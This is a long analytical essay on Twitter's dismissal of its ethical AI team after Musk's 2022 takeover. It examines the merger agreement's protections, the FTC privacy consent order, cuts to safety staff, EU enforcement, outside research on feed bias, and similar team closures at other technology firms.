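META's work stopped before Musk took over. Chowdhury told WIRED that the team had put its projects on hold because of the coming sale, and that it had been clearly told "not to rock the boat". *Elon Musk axes Twitter's ethical AI team*, published by ForkLog, is one of several articles that repeat her account. She did not say who gave the instruction, but it presumably came from the old management, since Musk did not yet control the company. The managers had an obvious motive, because an awkward finding about political bias could have caused trouble with a buyer who had strong views on the subject. Whatever the sale agreement required, META lost much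 of its independence under the old management.

Syme's *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers* summarises a WIRED report that staff hurried to publish studies in the weeks before the takeover because they feared dismissal. One former employee said they expected the runway to shut "when the Elon jumbo jet landed". This is consistent with the account of a pause, since a team that cannot begin new audits can still finish papers on old ones. A new owner also cannot withdraw a paper that other researchers have already read and copied.

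Chowdhury later said that some people mistook ethics work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific work. The remark was quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard where she became a fellow. It explains why the staff expected trouble, but it isn't evidence of what Musk thought about META.

### The dismissals of November 2022

The layoffs began on the evening of 3 November and continued the next day. Chowdhury posted a picture that seemed to show her locked out of her work e-mail. Kristian Lum, a researcher on the team, wrote that Twitter had let go "the entire META team minus one". Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen people who had lost their jobs. Twitter also dismissed its whole human rights team, which had investigated abuse of journalists, activists and dissidents.

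Twitter gave financial reasons for the layoffs. In an e-mail signed only "Twitter", it told its roughly 7,500 employees that the cuts were necessary "to ensure the company's success moving forward". Musk wrote on 4 November that he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Gizmodo cited press reports that he had earlier considered dismissing up to 75% of the staff and wanted to save up to $1 billion a year on servers and other infrastructure. Twitter did not immediately reply when Gizmodo asked whether work on AI accountability would continue.

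Someone at Twitter almost certainly decided to close META as a unit. The team lost nearly everyone when the company lost about half its staff, which cost-cutting alone does not explain. If Twitter had chosen whom to lay off at random, a team of seven would have had about a 6% chance of keeping one member or none, and a larger team would have had a much smaller chance.

The closure of META and the human rights team does not show that the new management was hostile to ethics work. A manager with a few days to halve the payroll might have cut both teams simply because neither kept the site running. The old management had already frozen hiring and, it seems, told META to keep quiet, so the new owner's clearest contribution was the speed and completeness of the cut.

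The decision also conflicted with what Musk had promised. When he agreed to buy Twitter, he said he wanted to make its algorithms open source by publishing their code, so that people would trust them more. Analytics Insight was one of the outlets that pointed out the mismatch, in *Musk Wanted Transparency in Twitter, Yet Fired the Team Behind It!* Soon after the takeover, he summed up the new policy as "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach", a line quoted in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* (2025), a study of how the old Twitter's algorithms affected accounts' visibility. Under that policy, the ranking system, which META had been studying, largely determines whose posts people see.

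The code of a ranking system does not show whom it favours, because the results also depend on what the models have learned and on how millions of people respond to posts. Huszár and colleagues could measure the effect on political parties only because Twitter had kept millions of users on the old feed and recorded what everyone saw. Publishing the code would therefore not have made a team like META unnecessary, though Musk could have believed it would.

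### What went with the team

META's published research was the safest part of its work. Anyone could still download the cropping study's code and run it on Wikidata's photos without Twitter's help. Outsiders could also read the political study's method, but they had neither the control group nor the records of what users had seen, and the dismissed staff lost access to both.

Much of the team's routine work had never been public. The catalogue of models, the answers to the risk questions and the engineers' training belonged to Twitter, and the new owner was free to keep using them. But someone had to know what the answers meant and which models still needed testing, and the one remaining member could hardly have known all of it. Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager on the team, wrote that other work was all "gone", namely research on giving users more choice over algorithms, the study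 of amplification, and new tools for building AI ethically.

The most serious loss may have been the unfinished work on political bias. Chowdhury said that META had been doing new research on this that could have helped Twitter and other social networks. A year after publishing evidence that its feed favoured the right, the company had still not explained why. Academics at New York University warned in an article for The Hill, *Musk's Twitter Shake-Up Could Deliver a Critical Blow to Social Media Research*, that the public might never learn what effect Musk's changes had unless the law gave researchers access to platforms' data.

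## What the Twitter sale agreement protected and what it left out

Elon Musk could dismiss nearly all of Twitter's ethics team a week after taking control because the sale contract did not prevent it. Twitter's directors had negotiated this contract, called a merger agreement, in April 2022. It secured a high price for shareholders and at least six years of legal protection for the directors. It also included a one-year promise to employees about pay, which they could not enforce, but no promises about Twitter's research, policies or stated mission.

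### How the agreement divided up protection

A merger agreement sets a company's price and both sides' duties until the sale closes. It can also bind the buyer afterwards, but such a promise is worth little unless it lasts long enough to matter and someone outside the buyer's control can sue to enforce it.

The full agreement is in Twitter's *Proxy Statement* (2022), which the company sent to shareholders before they voted on the sale. Musk agreed to pay $54.20 in cash for each share, about 38% above the price just before he disclosed his stake. Twitter could also ask a court to make Musk complete the purchase, a right called "specific performance", as long as his lenders provided their share of the money.

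That right soon proved valuable. In *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, the legal scholars Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023) note that an index of large technology companies fell by 10% between the signing and 8 July, when Musk tried to withdraw. Twitter sued him four days later, alleging in its *Verified Complaint* (2022) that he was refusing to honour his obligations "to Twitter and its stockholders". Musk gave in just before the trial and paid the full price.

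Other clauses protected Musk until the sale closed. Farrell Fritz's *Inside the Merger Agreement between Elon Musk and Twitter*, a law firm's guide to the deal, explains that buyers want to stop a company from making big changes, such as dismissing staff, before they take over. Twitter therefore promised to try to run its business as usual and to keep the main parts of its organisation largely intact. For six months this gave the company a reason not to break up its teams, but the promise was to Musk and ended when he took over. These clauses did not require Twitter to stop studying bias, and auditing a ranking model was ordinary business for the ethics team, so the managers who reportedly told the team to keep quiet were probably being cautious.

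For one year after the sale, Musk's holding company had to give the remaining employees at least the same base pay and similar bonus opportunities and benefits. If it dismissed them during that year, it had to offer severance at least as good as under Twitter's existing plans. However, the clause gave employees no right to sue and did not require anyone to keep employing them. Twitter could enforce the promise, but Musk owned Twitter after the sale.

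The agreement gave directors and officers much better protection. Musk's side had to cover the cost of legal claims over what they had done before the sale, and could not weaken that protection for six years. It also had to keep them insured, even if the premiums tripled. They could sue in their own names to enforce these terms, and the company would pay their reasonable legal fees. Any later buyer of the whole company would inherit these duties. The clause also covered employees who already had similar rights, but only for claims about their past work.

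| Who or what | What the agreement promised | For how long | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $54.20 a share in cash | Until the sale closed | Twitter, by asking a court to make Musk buy |
| Directors and officers | Cover for legal claims over their past work, plus insurance | At least six years | Each of them, at the company's expense |
| Employees | The same base pay, similar benefits and existing severance terms | One year | Twitter, which Musk owned |
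| Research, policies and mission | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody |

Directors have good reason to want such protection, because any sale can lead to lawsuits against the people who approved it. But the clause also shows that the deal's lawyers knew how to write a promise that would outlast a change of owner.

### What each group gained

Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that the sale paid shareholders $11.4 billion more than their shares had been worth on the market. Musk already owned about 9.5% of the company, so the other shareholders received about $10.3 billion of this premium. The study puts the gains of Twitter's four top executives at $215.4 million, with $74.3 million for their shares and about $141 million in severance, benefits and share awards they had not yet earned. It puts the outside directors' gains at $92.9 million, of which $76.5 million went to Omid Kordestani.

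The figures for executives and directors are probably higher than their gains from the sale, because they appear to include the full value of shares these people already owned. Only about 27% of the purchase price was above the earlier market price, so the executives' gain on $74.3 million of shares would be about $20 million.

Musk could also dispute whether the $141 million was owed. Under the severance policy that Twitter described to shareholders, executives qualified for a year's salary and early payment of share awards if the company dismissed them without cause within a year of the sale. Former chief executive Parag Agrawal and three other senior officials later sued for $128 million, saying that Musk had denied them severance. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Settles Suit by Ex-Twitter CEO Over Denied Severance Pay* (2025) reports that they settled on undisclosed terms almost three years after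 the sale. Three other former senior employees, who claimed more than $53 million, settled at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, X Corp. Strike Deal in Another Twitter Severance Lawsuit* (2025).

Ordinary employees got none of the premium except on shares they owned. The agreement preserved existing severance terms for a year, so Bebchuk and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that it promised no compensation to people who lost their jobs. But it added nothing to those terms, and it restricted Twitter's power to improve them before the sale closed. Bebchuk and colleagues estimate that paying $50,000 to each of the 3,700 people dismissed in the first round would have cost $185 million, or 1.8% of the other shareholders' premium. Musk said he offered everyone dismissed three months' severance, 50% more than the law required. If so, the extra money was his decision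 and not something Twitter's directors had negotiated.

The promise to the remaining staff was easy to evade. Musk told them to expect 80-hour weeks, ended remote work and soon asked them to accept long, intense hours or leave. Someone who works twice as long for the same salary earns half as much per hour, and Bebchuk and colleagues consider this a breach of at least the spirit of the agreement.

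Twitter had also made public commitments on hateful conduct, election misinformation, human rights and the environment. Before signing, Musk had criticised its approach to speech and said he preferred temporary suspensions to permanent bans. The directors obtained no limits on what he could change. Bebchuk and colleagues add that the directors seem not to have asked even for informal assurances. This is harder to establish, because public filings and statements need not cover everything raised in private. Still, Agrawal told employees after the signing that nobody knew what direction the company would take, which suggests he had no assurances to pass on.

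### The case against relying on directors

Bebchuk and colleagues argue from these facts to a general conclusion about company leaders. Their argument has five premises:

1. Twitter's leaders could have refused to sell. They had adopted a "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile purchase extremely expensive by letting the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply.
2. They had clear warning that Musk might cut jobs and abandon the company's policies.
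3. Some useful protection for employees would have cost very little compared with the premium.
4. The leaders negotiated other valuable terms, including some that benefited themselves.
5. They obtained no effective protection for employees or for the mission.

The authors conclude that Twitter's leaders chose to disregard these interests. They also think company leaders in general will not protect employees or the public beyond what serves shareholders and the leaders themselves, and that mission statements are "mostly for show".

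The third premise is much more convincing for severance than for the mission. A buyer spending $44 billion can afford $185 million in severance, but Musk wanted to change how Twitter treated speech. A promise to keep the old rules would have denied him much of what he was paying for and might have ended the talks.

The Twitter sale was unusually public, but one sale cannot show how company leaders behave in general. Bebchuk and Kastiel had already examined two large groups of acquisitions with another legal scholar, Roberto Tallarita. One study covered more than 100 public companies acquired between 2000 and 2019, and the other covered more than 120 acquired in the first two years of the Covid pandemic. Both found the same pattern as at Twitter, with leaders generally disregarding the interests of employees and other outsiders when they negotiated a sale.

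### Promises that nobody writes down

The study also challenges an older theory that boards should have the power to block takeovers because they will use it to protect staff. The theory is based on the fact that employees rely on many promises that are not in any contract, which economists call implicit promises. For example, an engineer may spend years learning a system that no other company uses, on the understanding that her employer will still want her when she has finished.

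Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers, in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), argued that a buyer can profit by breaking a company's promises to its employees. Suppose ten employees each accept $20,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere, for five years, because they expect secure and better-paid work later. Together they give up $1 million. If a buyer dismisses them in the sixth year, it avoids the higher pay and can use part of the saving to offer shareholders a better price. The shareholders gain only at the employees' expense, and the company is no more productive. Other employees may then refuse to make similar sacrifices, which harms shareholders too in the long run.

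Supporters of this theory, and of a related one by the legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout, therefore want directors to have considerable power over takeovers and expect them to use it to make sure employees share in the gains from a sale. According to Bebchuk and colleagues, Twitter's directors had this power and did not use it for the employees, so giving directors more of it would not help.

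This is good evidence against the proposed remedy, but not against the diagnosis that a buyer can gain by breaking the old managers' promises, whether or not those managers try to prevent it. Twitter is a doubtful example, though. Musk spent months trying to avoid paying the agreed price, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had expected the savings on staff to cover it.

Ethics staff depend on implicit promises more than most employees do. Rumman Chowdhury had joined Twitter to change its products. An employment contract could specify her salary, but it could hardly guarantee that managers would tolerate embarrassing findings. For that she relied on an understanding with the people who hired her, which Musk had never agreed to. The theory also predicts that employees who expect a sale will stop investing in long projects, which fits reports that Twitter's researchers hurried to publish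 studies before he arrived.

### Could the directors have done otherwise?

Twitter was a Delaware corporation, and under the 1986 Delaware ruling *Revlon*, directors who have decided to sell a company must try to get the highest price for its shareholders. This duty can be read as leaving Twitter's board little choice. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that the board was free to turn Musk down until it signed, so it could have made better severance a condition of signing. After signing, only a clearly better offer from another bidder could have put that condition at risk, and none appeared.

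The authors also doubt that shareholders would have rejected a slightly less generous deal, since 98.6% voted for the one they got. But shareholders voted in September, when the fall in technology shares had made $54.20 look very attractive, so the vote is weaker evidence of what they would have accepted in April.

An article in the National Law Review raises a more basic objection, quoting Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who wrote that directors "must make stockholder welfare their sole end" and may consider other interests only as a means to it. If Strine is right, Twitter's directors had the power to hold out for employees but no legal right to do so for the employees' own sake. Bebchuk and colleagues do not accuse the directors of breaking the law, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

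Even under Strine's rule, the directors could have defended some extra severance. Employees who fear a sale may leave before it closes, and if Musk had managed to withdraw, shareholders would have been left with a weaker company. Severance that persuaded employees to stay would have protected shareholders from that.

Several critics interviewed by Board Agenda, a magazine about corporate governance, thought the study claimed too much. Suren Gomtsian, a business law professor at Leeds University, said the sale shows nothing about how companies treat their commitments in normal times. Directors who sell a company are about to leave it, and its employees become the new owner's responsibility. This is a fair limit on the claim that mission statements are for show, but ethics teams most need protection when a company is being sold.

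Richard Leblanc, a governance professor at York University in Toronto, pointed out that no "constituency statute" required Twitter's board to consider employees. These state laws allow directors to consider the interests of people other than shareholders, but most don't require it. The companies in the 2000–2019 study were all subject to such laws, and their leaders still generally disregarded employees. Permission alone evidently does little, though a law that required directors to consider employees might do more.

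The writer Mark Goyder rejected the choice between shareholders and employees. He told Board Agenda that directors owe their duty to the company, and through it to people with long-term ties to it, especially employees. On this view, Twitter's board could have refused Musk's offer even at a good price. The view is hard to reconcile with Strine's reading of Delaware law, though it is attractive.

Petrucci and Subramanian (2024), in *Stakeholder Amnesia in M&A Deals*, agree that concern for employees and communities is "virtually non-existent" in merger deals, even at companies that show it in their everyday business. In an earlier draft, they argued that directors should behave differently in future sales. Bebchuk and colleagues think this is unrealistic and would rely on laws that bind companies from outside.

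### What a clause for an ethics team would need

To protect the work of Twitter's ethics team, the sale agreement would have had to list duties that a court could check. A clause that only required Musk to keep the team would have achieved little, because he could have kept the staff and ignored their work. The agreement might, for example, have required Twitter to keep its 1% control group on the old feed, measure each year how ranking affected the reach of political parties, give named researchers the data and publish the results. A court can tell whether a company has published a report, but not whether a product manager gave it enough weight, so a contract can protect a team's continuity and independence better than its influence.

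The team's members would be poor choices to enforce the clause. The agreement was written on the assumption that departing staff would give up their legal claims in return for severance, so the people who knew most about a breach might already have given up the right to sue. An outside foundation would be safer, as it would have been for DeepMind. The agreement would have to give the foundation the right to sue, as it did for the directors, and the right to demand specific performance, since nobody could easily put a price on research that the company had stopped.

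An ethics clause lasting one year, like the protection for employees' pay, would be too short, since Twitter's study of political bias relied on an experiment that had run for years. The six years given to directors would be more useful. But the directors' protection can end because the time limit for suing over past decisions eventually passes, while an ethics clause has no natural end because a company keeps releasing new models. Twitter would also have needed to change its tests as its products changed. The outside body would have had to approve those changes, because otherwise Musk could have replaced a demanding test with an easy one.

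Employing seven people for six years would have cost $21 million, assuming $500,000 a year each including overheads. That is about 0.2% of the other shareholders' premium. Musk's larger concession would have been to let people he could not silence publish findings about his product. He might have resisted this less than a promise to keep Twitter's content rules, because he had said he wanted its algorithms to be open to inspection.

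The directors would still have needed to justify the clause under Delaware law. Shareholders were selling for cash and would have no stake in Twitter once the sale closed, so later research on its feed could not benefit them as shareholders. The best argument would have been that the clause kept researchers from leaving before the closing date, but that is a weak justification for a six-year commitment.

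## What remained of safety work at Twitter after the cuts, 2022 to 2026

The sale agreement did not protect Twitter's ethics research, but Elon Musk inherited a legal duty that he had not negotiated and could not cancel. In May 2022, five months before the sale closed, Twitter had settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The settlement included a consent order, which binds a company to stated duties for a fixed period. Twitter therefore allows a comparison, within one company, between safety work that a regulator required and safety work that depended on what the new management wanted.

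### What the consent order required

The case was about e-mail addresses and phone numbers that users had given Twitter to secure their accounts. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter also used them to target advertisements. The FTC said this broke a 2011 order that barred Twitter from misleading users about privacy. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*, and accepted a stricter order without admitting the allegations.

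X Corp., the company into which Musk merged Twitter, attached the full order to its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), in which it asked for the order to be ended. The order gave Twitter 180 days, until 22 November 2022, to set up a privacy and security programme with at least one qualified employee in charge. Staff must assess the risks before launching or changing any product that handles personal information. If a risk is serious, they must write a report that describes the safeguards, explains why they decided against any others, and records whether the company approved the product.

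Twitter's ethics team had hoped to review algorithms in a similar way, but its reviews had much less behind them.

| | The ethics team's reviews | Privacy reviews under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Bias and other harms of Twitter's algorithms | Privacy and security of personal information |
| When they happen | When product teams cooperate | Before every relevant launch or change |
| Record | Whatever the company chooses to keep or publish | A written report that the FTC can demand |
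| Outside check | None required | An assessor approved by the FTC, every two years |
| After a change of owner | The new owner can end them | The duty passes to Twitter's successors |

The assessor may not rely mainly on what managers say, and must explain what evidence supports each finding. A senior manager must certify each year that the company is complying. The FTC can demand further information at any time, and the company has 14 days to answer under penalty of perjury.

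None of this protected the kind of work the ethics team had done. A ranking model that favoured one political party would break the order only if Twitter also mishandled personal information or misled people about it.

### The responsible officers resign

Twitter dismissed the ethics team on 3 and 4 November 2022. Its chief information security officer and chief compliance officer resigned on 9 November, and its chief privacy officer resigned on 10 November, twelve days before the new programme was due. The general counsel's post had been vacant since the day of the sale.

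Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, wrote in a letter to a congressional committee that nobody left at Twitter was responsible for adapting its data policies to the order (FTC, 2024). The government also had trouble finding witnesses. Fortune (2023) reports that nearly every employee identified as a point person for privacy or data security had resigned or been dismissed before the FTC could speak to them.

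Although the order could require Twitter to fill a post, the person appointed was free to resign. The order may even have given the officers a reason to leave, since few people want to certify to a regulator that a programme works when half the people running it have just lost their jobs.

The order also relied on the board of directors, which had to receive the written programme and any evaluations of it at least once a quarter. This rule makes sense when directors can challenge the chief executive, but Musk had been Twitter's only director since 27 October, so any report on risks he had created would have gone to him.

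Twitter had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young as its outside assessor in July 2022, and the two had agreed that the firm's staff would start work at the company in January 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) summarises the testimony of David Roque, the partner in charge. When his firm called in December, Twitter said it did not have enough people to help with the audit. The firm asked again at least weekly. In February, Twitter offered a start date of 15 March. Roque's firm thought this left too little time to test everything before the deadline, so it resigned.

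Roque testified that the departures had "left holes operationally", because many of the employees in charge of particular controls had gone. Twitter had also lost its entire internal audit team. He wondered whether any remaining executive knew the programme well enough to sign a statement that it was working.

### How the order limited access to users' data

The best evidence that the order protected users comes from December 2022. Musk had invited several journalists to examine Twitter's internal records for a project known as the Twitter Files. According to Khan's letter, Musk reportedly told staff to give one outsider "full access to everything at Twitter". Staff gave this person a company laptop and an internal account, and planned to give the account more powers than an ordinary employee's.

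Such access could have exposed users' private messages and phone numbers. Long-serving security employees intervened because they feared the access would violate the FTC's order. In the end, the journalists did not use the systems directly, and Twitter employees looked up material for them.

Khan based this account partly on sworn testimony from former employees. She was also defending her agency against a committee that had accused it of harassing Musk, so she had good reason to give the order credit. Testimony from Andrew Sayler, formerly Twitter's director of security engineering, supports part of her account. According to Gizmodo, he said that Musk's requests to give outsiders access without the usual vetting made him doubt Musk's commitment to security and privacy.

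The employees might have objected even without the order, since few security engineers would give a visitor unlimited access to private data. But the order strengthened their position considerably. Security engineers could say that one of Musk's plans might break a binding order, only months after Twitter had agreed to pay $150 million for breaking the last one, whereas an ethics researcher who opposed a plan could offer only a professional opinion. The engineers could also raise the point without permission and without a role in launch decisions.

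The order was less effective when Musk wanted a product quickly. In November 2022 Twitter began selling its blue check mark through a subscription called Twitter Blue. The mark had previously shown that Twitter had verified a user's identity. A former privacy and security leader testified that the company moved too fast to carry out its normal review. Tech Newsday's *Musk may have violated FTC order on privacy, security* calls this the most solid charge against him. However, the subscription first went on sale about two weeks before the order's deadline for the new review system, so the missed review may have broken only Twitter's own rules and whatever the 2011 order still required.

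Stopping the journalists' access took only a few employees who controlled the accounts, but a launch review needs a working department with enough time to examine the product. That department had just lost its leaders.

### X's attempts to end the order

In July 2023, the month Musk renamed the platform X, the company asked a federal court to end the order and stop the FTC from questioning him under oath. The FTC had sent Twitter three letters demanding information before the sale closed, and afterward it sent 17 more, which contained over 200 separate demands. X called this harassment. The government replied that five rounds of job cuts had given it reason to ask whether the company could still comply. Its lawyers wrote that Musk had at times given orders that "may have jeopardized data privacy and security" (quoted in Axios' *DOJ*, 2023).

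X's strongest evidence came from Roque, who testified that he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before his audit began. FTC staff had listed procedures they wanted his firm to carry out and suggested they expected it to find faults. He also said his firm resigned because of X's delays and loss of staff. Together, the two complaints show an independent assessor under pressure from both the company that paid it and the regulator that approved it.

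The court refused X's request in November 2023 without ruling on the alleged harassment. The duties came from an FTC order, which the judge had no power to lift.

In May 2026 X therefore asked the FTC itself to cancel the order, or at least to end it by 31 December. X says it has spent nearly $17 million on the order since 2022, about $4 million a year. It also says that its current assessor, FTI Consulting, found no material breach between May 2023 and May 2025, and that European and Californian privacy laws already require much of the same work.

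FTI's finding is the best available sign that the programme recovered. But the quotations from FTI's report come from X, with parts of the surrounding text blacked out. The period covered also begins seven months after the sale, so the finding is not evidence that the programme worked in the winter of 2022, when the responsible officers had left and Ernst & Young could not start its audit.

X argues that the FTC's order binds "a company that no longer exists". The old board, the executives and the engineers behind the advertising system have all left, so in X's view there is nobody left to correct. In 2022 the FTC treated the departure of the privacy officers as a reason to watch the company more closely, but X now presents it as evidence of a fresh start.

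US senators objected in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that this would let any company escape its duties by changing its name. The objection is a little unfair to X, which also says that it has rebuilt its privacy programme and removed the fault that led to the order. But staff turnover alone is a poor reason to end a duty written to bind a company's successors. If the FTC accepted that reason, a buyer that dismissed everyone responsible for compliance would have a better case for ending the order than a buyer that kept them.

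X also describes the order as a threat to free speech. In December 2022 FTC staff asked Twitter to identify every journalist with access to its internal documents. Khan replied that her staff wanted to know only how users' data was protected and had accepted an answer limited to that. X has a point about the wording of the request, which covered journalists whether or not they had seen any personal information. Over the order's twenty years, officials with very different aims will enforce it, and some may misuse it.

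The FTC may also choose to drop its order against X. The government's 2025 plan for AI told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. X says that preparing for assessments takes its engineers' time away from AI. The FTC (2026) invited public comments in June on X's petition to scrap the order. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and 14 other organisations opposed the petition, while a coalition of 12 states supported it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The FTC had announced no decision by early October 2026.

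### What the company chose to keep

No comparable order governed Twitter's trust and safety department. The best figures on its staff come from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that can require platforms to explain how they protect users. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), the regulator sent X a legal notice in June 2023 requiring it to answer questions about online hate for the period from January 2022 to May 2023.

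X's answers, summarised in eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, show that it had cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by a third since the sale. The number of content moderators it employed directly had fallen by more than half, and the number of public policy staff by almost 80%. Information Age reports that the number of safety engineers fell from 279 to 55. The South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk’s X tells watchdog it has shed 1,000 ‘safety’ staff* puts the total number of people who had left the department at 1,213, including contractors.

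The department as a whole lost a smaller share of its staff than the ethics team, which kept only one person. Someone cutting costs might choose this, because a platform without moderators soon loses advertisers and breaks laws on illegal content, while ending bias research has no immediate visible effect. But the 80% cut in engineers was more serious than the overall figure suggests, because engineers build the systems that find harmful posts among millions, while moderators deal with one post or account at a time.

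Safety engineers seem to have left at roughly the same rate as everyone else, so they were not necessarily a special target. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the company had shrunk from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500, also a cut of about 80%. The department's smaller overall loss is harder to compare with Musk's total, because the department's figure includes contractors and his apparently did not.

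During the same period the company restored many accounts that it had banned. Women's Agenda reports that it reinstated 6,103 accounts between November 2022 and May 2023, apparently counting only those based in Australia. The company had banned 194 of these for hateful conduct, and X told the regulator that it gave the returning accounts no extra scrutiny. The reinstatements probably increased the department's workload while the company was cutting its staff.

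Twitter also closed its Trust and Safety Council, a group of about 100 outside organisations and experts that had advised it since 2016. Three members had resigned a few days earlier, saying that users were becoming less safe. The rest were due to meet company managers on 12 December 2022, but Twitter e-mailed them beforehand to say that the council was closed. It said that the council was no longer the best structure for bringing in outside views. Google had given a similar reason for closing DeepMind's health panel, which, like the council, could advise and complain but had no right to continue operating.

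Australia's law allowed the regulator to demand answers from X, which no journalist or advisory council could do. The law did not specify how many safety engineers X had to employ, and the regulator published X's staffing figures in January 2024, more than a year after the dismissals.

### Europe's investigations and penalties

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than Australia's reporting rules. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and to keep an independent compliance function. It also entitles qualified researchers to some of the platforms' data. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover under the law.

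Binding rules gave the European Commission more power over Twitter than voluntary ones had. When the company left the EU's voluntary code against disinformation in May 2023, the Commission could do little except complain. But the company could not opt out of the Digital Services Act while it had users in Europe. The Commission opened formal proceedings under the Act in December 2023 and announced its first provisional findings in July 2024. In January 2025 it told the company to hand over internal documents about its ranking system and keep records of any future changes to that system.

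In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. It found that the paid blue check mark misled users about who was behind an account, that X's public archive of advertisements did not work properly, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Musk responded by calling for the EU to be abolished. X challenged the fine in court, arguing that the investigation was superficial and unfair.

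The finding about researchers is the most relevant to the ethics team's old work, but it does not replace that work. Public data can show what people post and how many others like it. The team and its colleagues had also used private records of which posts appeared on each user's screen.

The most relevant part of the European case is the inquiry into X's ranking system. The December 2025 decision did not settle that inquiry, and in January 2026, more than two years after opening proceedings, the Commission extended it to X's move to a ranking system based on Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI. An internal team could have tested such a change before users saw it, if X had allowed the team to do so.

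New York has taken a narrower approach with a law, signed in December 2024, that requires large platforms to disclose how they deal with hate speech, harassment and disinformation. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. X argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed the challenge and compared the requirement to publishing the calories in fast food, according to RMF24's *Koniec tajemnic platformy X?* The comparison fits the disclosure of X's rules, but finding out how the ranking system affects political speech still requires an experiment.

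### Who measures the feed now

Musk kept part of his promise to open Twitter's algorithms to inspection. On 31 March 2023 the company published much of the code that selects posts for the home feed. It left out the training data and the models' learned weights, so outsiders could see how the parts fitted together but could not reproduce anyone's feed.

Readers of the released code also found labels marking whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Musk himself. An engineer said the company used them only to measure how changes to the feed affected different groups, which is close to what an ethics team would want. Musk said the labels should not be there, and the company soon removed them from the public code. Outsiders do not know whether it also stopped measuring these effects.

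Studying the platform from outside also became harder in the same months. Twitter had given academics free access to millions of posts a month. In February 2023 it announced that free access would end. Its new packages for large users reportedly started at $42,000 a month, far more than most research groups can afford.

Hickey and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, searched English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023 for hateful terms, using some of the last data available under the old arrangement. They filtered the results with software that scores how abusive a text is. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the sale than in the months before it, and the average hateful post received about 70% more likes. The increase lasted at least until May 2023, so it was more than a brief reaction to the news.

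Musk had claimed the opposite in November 2022, writing that views of hate speech were down by a third from their level before a spike around the takeover. He was counting views over a few weeks, while Hickey and colleagues counted posts and likes over many months. Both figures could be accurate, because a platform can carry more hateful posts while showing each one to fewer people. But the rise in likes makes that explanation less plausible over the longer period, and outsiders cannot tell without the company's records of views.

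The increase had begun shortly before Musk took control. His impending takeover may still have contributed, because users knew he was coming and some may have been testing the limits, but the timing is a poor guide to the cause. After the sale, Twitter dismissed moderators, restored banned accounts and began selling check marks, while some users left and others returned. Comparing the months before and after the sale cannot separate the effects of these changes.

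In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2023 they assigned almost 5,000 active American users to either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks, and compared their political views. Users who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions, including which policies mattered most to them and how they saw the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Moving from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

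The researchers think this difference arose because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching back. If this is right, a user cannot undo the feed's influence just by turning the ranking off. Twitter's old method of comparing ranked and unranked feeds could then also miss effects that had already changed whom people followed.

This experiment is the closest thing to a successor to the 2021 study of political amplification, and it improves on that study in one respect by measuring changes in people's opinions as well as the reach of posts. But the researchers had to recruit and pay volunteers, who may differ from other users, whereas the 2021 study drew on tens of millions of accounts whose feeds Twitter already controlled. The results were also not published until February 2026, two and a half years after the experiment.

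The 2021 study had already found that the feed favoured the right under the old management, so the new results do not show that Musk caused this. Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that ran at the same time under Musk, so they could not measure how either had changed since the sale.

The effect of losing the ethics team is even harder to isolate, because nearly all its members left in the same weeks as thousands of other employees. Estimating it would require comparing Twitter with a version of the company that had the same owner, policies and other layoffs but kept the team. The team also had no power to stop a launch, so even if it had stayed and found the cause of the political tilt that Twitter measured in 2021, it might have persuaded nobody to act. No outside study since the sale has had the data to explain that tilt.

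## Ethics teams cut under the same owner, 2020 to 2024

Twitter might have closed its ethics team even if Elon Musk had never bought the company. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's streaming service Twitch all cut or broke up similar teams between 2020 and 2024 without changing owners. The comparison with Twitter is imperfect because journalists rarely report on teams that carry on as before, so these cases can show how companies close ethics teams but not how often they do it.

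| Team | Date | Size | What the company did | Reason it gave | What replaced the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | December 2020 to February 2021 | Two leaders left | Kept the team under a new head | One leader resigned, by Google's account; the other broke its code of conduct | A larger responsible AI group |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | 20 to 24 | Dispersal, with no guarantee of a job | Separate teams for specific issues would work better | Other teams at Meta |
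| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | October 2022 and March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, 7 at the end | Dispersal, then elimination | More people in product teams now did this work | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
| Twitch, responsible AI | March 2023 | "A handful" | Elimination | The economy, for the layoffs as a whole | A general duty on every team working on AI products |
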